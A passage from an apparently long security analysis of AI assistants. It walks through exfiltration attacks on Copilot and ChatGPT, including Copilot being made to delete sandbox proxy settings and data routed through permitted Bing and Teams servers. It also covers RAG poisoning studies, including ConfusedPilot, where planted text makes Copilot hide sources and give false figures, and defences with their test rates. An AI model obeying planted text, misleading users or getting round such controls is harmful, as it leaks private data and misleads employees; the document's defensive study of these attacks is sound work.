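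The third route was code. Microsoft's documentation said the code sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. But the sandbox relied on settings that directed programs to an intermediary server. The researchers had Copilot delete those settings, and the program then connected directly to the internet. This took far less work than ChatMate, which had needed to escape from the sandbox.

Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the code route on 17 September, the file route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November, so the image route stayed open for at least 12 weeks after Cato reported it. Cato says it knows of no affected customers.

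### Trusted services that contact the attacker

In each of these attacks, the machine that contacted the attacker's server belonged to the assistant's provider or ran on the provider's behalf.

| Attack | What contacted the attacker | Why the control did not stop it |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | A Teams server | The policy permitted Teams and covered only the browser |
| ZombieAgent | OpenAI's servers | The rule barred altered addresses but allowed a choice among fixed ones |
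| SearchLeak | A Bing server | The policy permitted Bing and covered only the browser |
| ChatMate | The computer under the sandbox | Only the sandbox lacked internet access |
| ReLeak, image | A Bing server | The policy covered only the browser |
| ReLeak, file | A service that inspects stored files | The policy covered only the browser |
| ReLeak, code | The sandbox itself | A program could delete the settings that restricted it |

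A vendor has good reason to put its own services on the permitted list, but most of them were built for other purposes. An image search can usefully and harmlessly fetch any picture a user points to, but the same feature becomes an outbound channel once a model with access to private data can supply the address.

The length of the list matters too. Suppose that each of the 29 entries on Copilot's list had a 2 per cent chance of including a service that fetches supplied addresses, independently of the others. The chance that at least one did would be

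1 − 0.98²⁹ ≈ 0.44.

An entry on the list of permitted sites that covers every SharePoint customer is far more dangerous than one for a set of icons. Varonis recommends that firms check their permitted sites for any that fetch web addresses on a user's behalf. A firm that builds its own assistant can do this in an afternoon if its list has three entries.

Repairing one route leaves the service behind it in place, so data may still leak through that service another way. By 20 August 2026, about ten weeks after Microsoft patched SearchLeak, Cato had reported another leak through Bing. Microsoft may have repaired a different weakness in June, or closed one Bing feature and left another open. Customers cannot tell which, because the published accounts do not explain the June repair.

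New features also keep adding outbound channels. An assistant that only answers questions doesn't need to write PDF files or run Python, and researchers used each of these functions to get data out of Copilot. ZombieAgent became more dangerous when OpenAI made it easier to connect ChatGPT to mail and file stores. That feature left its test phase in the same month that OpenAI patched the flaw. A list of channels that was complete when a firm approved an assistant may therefore be incomplete after the next update.

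### Broken barriers or channels left open

One could argue that these attacks show that closing channels does not work. Microsoft, a large software company with a strong interest in protecting Copilot, had filters, a browser policy and an isolated sandbox. Three research teams still got data out within 18 months, two of them through the same code tool. If Microsoft cannot keep the channels closed, the example firm's purchasing department probably cannot either. On this view, the firm should assume that some channel is open and keep suppliers' documents away from the assistant.

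The other reading is that Copilot's channels were narrow but never closed. Its answers could include images, which the browser could load from a long list of sites. According to the article SoylentNews reposted, Copilot also had blanket permission to send requests to Microsoft's domains. A policy with 29 exceptions leaves more ways out than a window that displays only plain text. On this reading, ChatGPT's channels weren't closed either, because it could still open web pages of an attacker's choosing.

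The second reading fits most of the evidence. Five of the seven routes used a service that was free to contact outside servers. A sixth, ReLeak's code route, got past a block that worked only if programs used the approved connection. Only ChatMate broke through a barrier that would have held if the software had worked as designed, and even there the computer on the other side had an internet connection it didn't need.

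Version 3 answers in plain text and has no code tool, file generation or web access. The image addresses in EchoLeak and SearchLeak would therefore appear as ordinary text. ChatMate would have no program to run, and ReLeak would have no file to leave behind. The model could not open any of the addresses in ZombieAgent's list. An employee could still copy such an address into a browser, which is a reason to strip addresses from answers as well.

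This comparison favours closing channels, but it is based on reasoning about a design, not on a test. It also offers little reassurance to a firm that buys an assistant, because a customer cannot tell a sandbox with no network connection from one that relies on a deletable setting. Microsoft's documentation described the second as if it were the first. The vendor may also add a function that reopens a channel without the firm noticing. A firm that builds Version 3 itself can leave the extra functions out, which is safer than switching them off in someone else's product.

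Repair time also matters to buyers. Microsoft took about two months to fix ChatMate and about eight to fix CoSnitch completely. During such a period, the vendor and the researchers know that a channel is open, but customers usually do not. The firm could reduce this risk by also restricting what the assistant reads, so that one open channel exposes a few supplier files rather than the whole corpus.

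### A selected sample

These five attacks are weak evidence of how often channels fail. Researchers publish when an attack works, and nobody counts the weeks they spent on assistants that leaked nothing. They also tend to study products that, like Copilot, have many users and offer rewards for finding flaws. They may never study a small internal tool with worse protection.

Four of the five cases concern one product, and the team behind EchoLeak also found ReLeak, so the cases are not independent. All the researchers work for companies that sell security products and so have a motive to stress how bad the flaws are. Ravia, for example, ends his account of EchoLeak by recommending Aim's own guardrails. Microsoft accepted and repaired the flaws in Copilot, so their existence is not in doubt. I would be more careful with claims about how much an attacker could have taken, since the SearchLeak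 demonstration extracted only a title.

The best-documented examples involve Microsoft, but other companies' products have had similar problems. Willison described EchoLeak in June 2025 as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, and The Hacker News lists later flaws in assistants from Notion, IBM, Anthropic and others. GeminiJack also sent data out through an image.

Some flaws never get a public explanation. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, has a one-sentence description of a Copilot flaw that could disclose information. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) credits Microsoft's Office security team with finding another, marks it as not exploited and gives it a severity of 7.5. Without knowing how these flaws worked, nobody outside Microsoft can say whether they used outbound channels that somebody thought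 were closed.

The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring. Cato says it knows of none, but a security company would learn of an attack mainly if a customer or the vendor reported it. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is stronger evidence, because the stolen data would have passed through its servers and it could search its logs. Even so, the request for an image through Bing looks much like any other image search, and an attacker who stole a single price would leave little evidence.

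### A test of the plain-text assistant

Independent testers could settle much of the dispute by attacking an assistant that displays only plain text and has no network access. The disclosed attacks all targeted products with more functions than that. A useful test would check the channels separately from the model's resistance to the attacker's instructions, because testers could miss an open channel if the model refuses to write the attacker's address.

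The testers might proceed as follows:

1. They build Version 3 with invented confidential files and replace the model's answers with text of their own, as if an attacker already controlled the model completely.
2. They put a different web address in each answer, all leading to a server they run. If a request arrives, the address shows which answer and which function produced it.
3. They repeat the test with one function added at a time, such as formatted answers, generated files or code.
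4. They include one version with a channel left open on purpose, to check that their server would notice a leak.
5. They keep the server running for several weeks, because background services can open a link long after the conversation has ended.

Testers of a commercial product cannot replace the model's answers, but they can log in as an employee and ask the model for the text they want. If it refuses, they would have to reword the request, as Lahav's team did with its speed test. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode would be an obvious product to test, with its connected apps limited to reading.

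If data escaped from the plain-text version, the argument for Version 3 would be seriously weakened, because the firm would have nothing left to remove. If data escaped only after the testers added files or code, firms would know which functions to leave out. If the testers found no leaks, that result would apply only to the version tested, so they would need to repeat the tests after each update. The testers should also have nothing to sell, so a university or a public body such as the NCSC would be suitable.

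## What harm remains when no data can leave

Even if independent testers attack Version 3 for weeks and no data escapes, the malicious contract is still among its 50,000 documents, and the model may follow an instruction or repeat a false sentence from it. The supplier can therefore influence what the purchasing manager believes, even though it can't read the firm's memo. The views differ on whether such an assistant should be called safe.

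### How a planted passage does damage

The simplest attack is a false statement. The manager asks what the supplier owes for late delivery, and an annex written to mislead gives too low a figure. *ToxicRAG* (2026) distinguishes this attack from prompt injection because the planted text contains claims but no instructions. A filter that looks for instructions would therefore miss it. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 are also of little help here, because they measured whether the model obeys planted instructions. A model can refuse all of those and still base its answer on a false document.

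An instruction can instead make the model leave something out. If the summary omits the contract's automatic renewal clause, every sentence in it may still be true, and the manager has no reason to doubt it.

A supplier can sway the assistant's answer even with true statements. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) studies passages that change an answer's stance through truthful but one-sided arguments. Fact-checking doesn't catch them because they contain no errors. Every bidder argues for itself in its tender, so the firm cannot treat one-sidedness as a sign of attack. But it could have the software retrieve the same number of passages from each bidder.

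An employee can also send data out. A planted passage might say that renewal requires the buyer to email the supplier a form stating the buyer's maximum budget. The assistant includes this step when it describes the procedure, and the employee fills in the form and sends it. No software control has failed, because a person sent the message. A false invoice can redirect a payment in a similar way. It lists new bank details for a real supplier, the assistant repeats them when an employee asks where to send a payment, and the money goes to the attacker.

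Fraudsters already try both tricks by ordinary email. The assistant makes them more convincing, because the employee asked the question and the answer comes from the firm's own software. But the attacker has to persuade an employee each time, and that employee sees exactly what they are sending. This makes theft slower than in Version 4, where the model can send data unnoticed.

### Two studies from 2024

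Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, measured how often planted texts produce a false answer. Each text consisted of the expected question, which made retrieval likely, followed by a passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that supported the false answer. They planted five texts for each of 100 questions in each of three databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. With eight models of the time, 88 to 99 per cent of the answers contained the false claim.

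The retriever returned five passages per question, and the planted texts usually filled all five places, leaving no genuine document in the prompt. We can therefore infer little from these rates about an attack with one false contract among four genuine memos. A second result is more relevant to the example firm, because it means a supplier need not know how an employee will word a question. When Zou and colleagues planted the false passages without the question, the attack still succeeded 57 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the database.

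*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested an insider's attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. In a fictional company, a saleswoman saved a false revenue report to the shared drive that held her manager's real one. When a director asked about sales, Copilot gave both sets of figures and linked to both reports, so the director had reason to be suspicious.

The saleswoman then added a sentence claiming that her report took precedence over all others, and Copilot gave only the false figures. She added another asking Copilot to withhold the source for privacy reasons, and Copilot left out the link. When she also marked the report as confidential, Copilot refused to answer the question, even though the director could open the real report.

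The first of these attacks took effect between 74 and 406 seconds after the file appeared, with longer delays when the drive held more documents. RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured delays but not success rates, and Copilot has changed since 2024. The mechanism still matters because it doesn't require an outsider, so even Version 1, which reads only staff documents and has no outbound channels, would be exposed to it.

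The damage can also outlast the planted file. If the director saves Copilot's answer as a new report, the false figures gain the credibility of the director's name. Even if the saleswoman then deletes her file, colleagues who ask about sales later will get the figures from the director's report. A note in the assistant's memory could spread the error in the same way. The firm can reduce this risk by keeping AI-written text out of the corpus, or by storing it with links to the documents behind it so that a correction reaches every copy.

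### One planted passage against newer models

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduced the attack to one planted text per question. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five single-text attacks on eight models, using 100 questions from each of three public collections. The system answered all of these questions correctly without an attack. Each planted passage had at most 100 words, and the model received five passages in total. The table gives the results of the most effective attack on each collection for five of the models.

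| Model | What the most effective passage did | Answers containing the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Named the right answer and denied it | 86–94% |
| GPT-4o | Varied by collection | 41–67% |
| GPT-5.2 | Directly told the model what to answer | 91–99% |
| GPT-5.5 | Presented the false answer as a recent correction | 69–91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Named the right answer and denied it (tied with other attacks on two collections) | 48–60% |

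Newer models were not reliably safer, and GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-4o. The result for GPT-5.5 is worrying for a firm because real contracts have amendments, so a false correction looks ordinary. Something similar happened with building regulations. The assistant repeated invented amendment notices in all 18 answers examined, often next to a value that was scored as correct.

However, these percentages probably overstate the danger, because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted any answer that contained the false claim, even one that rejected it. In one test in *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026), a small Llama model with no defence included the false claim in 60 of 100 answers, but a second model, used to judge the answers' meaning, classified only 35 as endorsing it. A stronger model may reject false claims more often.

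The retrieval step was also simpler than in many products. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that many published attacks become much weaker once the system splits documents into chunks and reranks the results, although the team's own attack, designed for such systems, did better. With a stricter scoring rule, He got false values into 33 of 150 answers (22 per cent) by planting five passages per question. That rate is far below those from 2024 but still too high for fire safety rules.

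A private corpus is more vulnerable because it contains facts that no model learned in training, such as the notice period in the firm's lease. The public questions concern facts that a model may have learned, which can help it resist a false passage.

### Defences inside the assistant

Zhurekbay and colleagues also tested five defences. Without any, the false correction succeeded against GPT-5.2 on 80 to 91 per cent of questions.

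| Defence | Success rate of the false correction |
|---|---|
| Reword the employee's question | 74–94% |
| Filter out passages that conflict with others or with the model's knowledge | 69–74% |
| Instruct the model to be sceptical | 16–37% |
| Answer from separate groups of passages and let them vote | 12–33% |
| Have the model compare the passages with its own knowledge | 4–8% |

The last defence looks best but is the least useful to the example firm, because the model has no knowledge of its own about the firm's contracts. Even on public facts, the defence's effectiveness depended on the model. With GPT-5-mini, the same attack still succeeded 52 to 77 per cent of the time. Zhurekbay and colleagues did not test the defences on GPT-5.5.

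Telling a model to be sceptical can also backfire. When Dahal and Xiong told their Llama model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, the share of answers endorsing the false claim rose from 35 to 61 per cent. A firm should therefore test such an instruction on its own model before relying on it.

Published results for filters may be too optimistic. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined 21 evaluations of defences and found that 12 did not report how many harmless documents the filter blocked at the setting used. Many also used planted texts that began with the exact question, which makes them easier to detect. A supplier's contract would not normally contain the employee's question. When Kumar and Sahaym removed only the question from the texts by Zou and colleagues, the retriever still returned 93 per cent of them, but the share that one filter missed rose from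 19 to 76 per cent.

### Citations and visible marks

An employee cannot tell from an answer's tone whether it is correct. In He's experiment, planting false passages reduced accuracy by 21.6 percentage points but reduced the share of strongly assertive answers by only 4.3 points.

Citations let employees check an answer, but they can also lead employees to trust it more than they should. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people answers from a commercial chatbot with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when citations were present, even if the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, so citations protect the firm only if someone opens them.

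The model should not decide which links to show, because planted text removed them in the Copilot experiment. Ordinary software can list every passage that was in the prompt, with its author and the relevant sentence. The list would expose the saleswoman's report, but it would not prove that a cited sentence is true. Software that checks answers against their citations has a similar limit. The checker in He's main experiment never identified a contradiction. It could only report that it could not confirm a claim, which is why the assistant refused so many questions.

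A coloured bar beside every outside passage would show the manager that a figure came from the supplier, but employees may not notice the bar after seeing it on hundreds of harmless answers. The evidence that source information helps comes from models rather than people. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested 13 models on conflicting claims and found that they consistently preferred credible sources, but could switch to a claim if less credible sources repeated it. Additional training reduced this effect by up to 79.2 per cent.

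### Agreement between independent sources

Software can also compare sources before it answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) has the model answer the question from each document separately. According to *Socrates-RAG* (2026), the software then links every pair of contradictory answers and looks for the largest set with no contradictions, favoring higher-ranked documents. If three documents give a notice period of six months and two give three months, the software will normally keep the first three. The tests used Mistral 7B, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4o mini, so they show little about current models.

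This method fails when the attacker supplies most of the evidence. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for unusual retrieval scores. It caught 59 of 60 answers containing the false claim when one of five passages was planted, but none when all five were. Software should therefore count authors rather than documents, so that five files from one supplier count as one source. Three staff memos that copied their figure from the same contract should also count as one.

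For many questions, only one of the firm's sources matters. If ten memos give a notice period of three months and the signed lease says six, the lease is right. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) acknowledges a similar limit for defences in the retriever, which may fail when the false document is a real match for the question. It gives the example of a legal assistant that retrieves a document containing an incorrect judgment. The firm needs a rule about which document prevails, such as the latest version signed by both parties. One recommendation is that answers name the regulation, edition and starting date they rely on.

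### Checks before a decision

He also recommends that a person verify any value that affects safety. At the example firm, someone would open the signed contract before accepting a price rise, and confirm new bank details by calling a number the firm already had. The reviewer has to use a source the attacker did not write, because rereading the answer or asking the assistant again only repeats the error.

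There is little evidence that such checks work. These experiments scored answers but did not track whether employees then made a payment or signed anything. Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, so it isn't safe to assume that people will look closely. Reviewers also notice a false number more easily than a missing clause, so they should look for a fixed list of terms, including renewal, penalties and liability.

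When someone does notice an error, the firm has to find its cause. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) describes RAGOrigin, which starts from a user's report of a wrong answer and scores the documents that may have produced it. The paper's published review praises the results against many attacks but notes that the method assumes honest reports. A dishonest supplier with access to the reporting form could try to have a competitor's accurate document removed.

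### A lesser harm or the main loss

Meta classes misinformation in an answer as a "lower consequence" outcome, and its rule does not try to prevent it. This ranking is reasonable because a stolen file cannot be recovered and one successful injection may expose many files, while a false answer affects one question and somebody may still correct it. False documents also misled people long before firms had assistants. Developers could not enforce a guarantee of true answers, and adding one to the rule might lead them to ignore the part they could enforce.

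But the ranking depends on what the firm does with the answers. A purchasing department may lose more by accepting a false price rise than by revealing the highest price it would pay. If a wrong answer makes a lawyer miss a deadline or a nurse give the wrong dose, the main harm has happened even if no data leaked. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of 118 papers, argues that researchers should not pool scores for different kinds of protection. By the same reasoning, a vendor that has tested Version 3 only for leaks can claim only that it is safe against leaks.

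A firm can estimate the yearly loss from false answers as

L = n × e × r × (1 − c) × h,

where n is the number of decisions based on an answer, e is the share for which the retriever returns a planted passage, r is the share of those in which the passage changes the answer, c is the share of errors that employees catch, and h is the average cost of an uncaught error. With 2,000 purchasing decisions, e = 1 per cent, r = 30 per cent, c = 50 per cent and h = $20,000, the expected loss is $60,000. If each error cost only $50, as it might for questions about expenses, the loss would be $150. The numbers are invented, but they show why one firm can accept Version 3 as it is and another needs checks on every large payment.

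The firm can measure r with the method of Dahal and Xiong, who ask each question four times: with and without planted text, and with and without the defence. If P is the share of poisoned questions on which the defence removes the false claim, and J is the share on which it introduces one, the net benefit is

N = P − J.

In one test, a defence called TrustRAG removed the false claim from 20 of 100 answers and introduced it in 20 others, so it appeared useless. When Dahal and Xiong read those 40 cases, they confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the introductions. In most of the other 14, the answer mentioned the false claim to question or reject it. The firm should therefore have people read a sample of the answers. It should also count refusals and errors on unpoisoned questions, since an assistant that refuses everything would never repeat a false claim.

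The firm could start estimating e from its retrieval logs, which show how often outside passages reach the prompt. To measure c, it could give employees realistic tasks with some falsified answers and count how many of those answers they catch before approving a practice payment. This trial would also show whether source lists and coloured bars change what employees do.
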